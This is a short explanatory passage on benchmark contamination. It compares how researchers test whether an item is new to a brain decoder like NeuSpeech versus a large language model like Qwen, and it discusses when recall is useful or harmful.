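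But showing that an item is new to a language model is much harder. Anyone can search the 360 Dutch sentences used to train NeuSpeech. According to Wu and colleagues, the Qwen models were trained on up to 36 trillion tokens. Even if the developer published all of that data, a search for exact text would miss translations and paraphrases. Researchers therefore have to rely on problems written after the model's release or generated at random. Problems written after release don't stay new for long, because later models may train on them.

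Retraining a large language model without one benchmark would also cost far too much for a routine check. Researchers can retrain a brain decoder on noise, or without one sentence, and compare the results. They can do the same with a probe or an adapter, which is why control tasks are practical there.

Finally, users often want a language model to recall facts, such as the capital of Australia or how a software library works. In contrast, a brain decoder that produces a sentence from memory may attribute words to someone who didn't intend them. Recall also has limits in language models, since remembering a repair from a public project doesn't help a programmer with a new fault in their own code.
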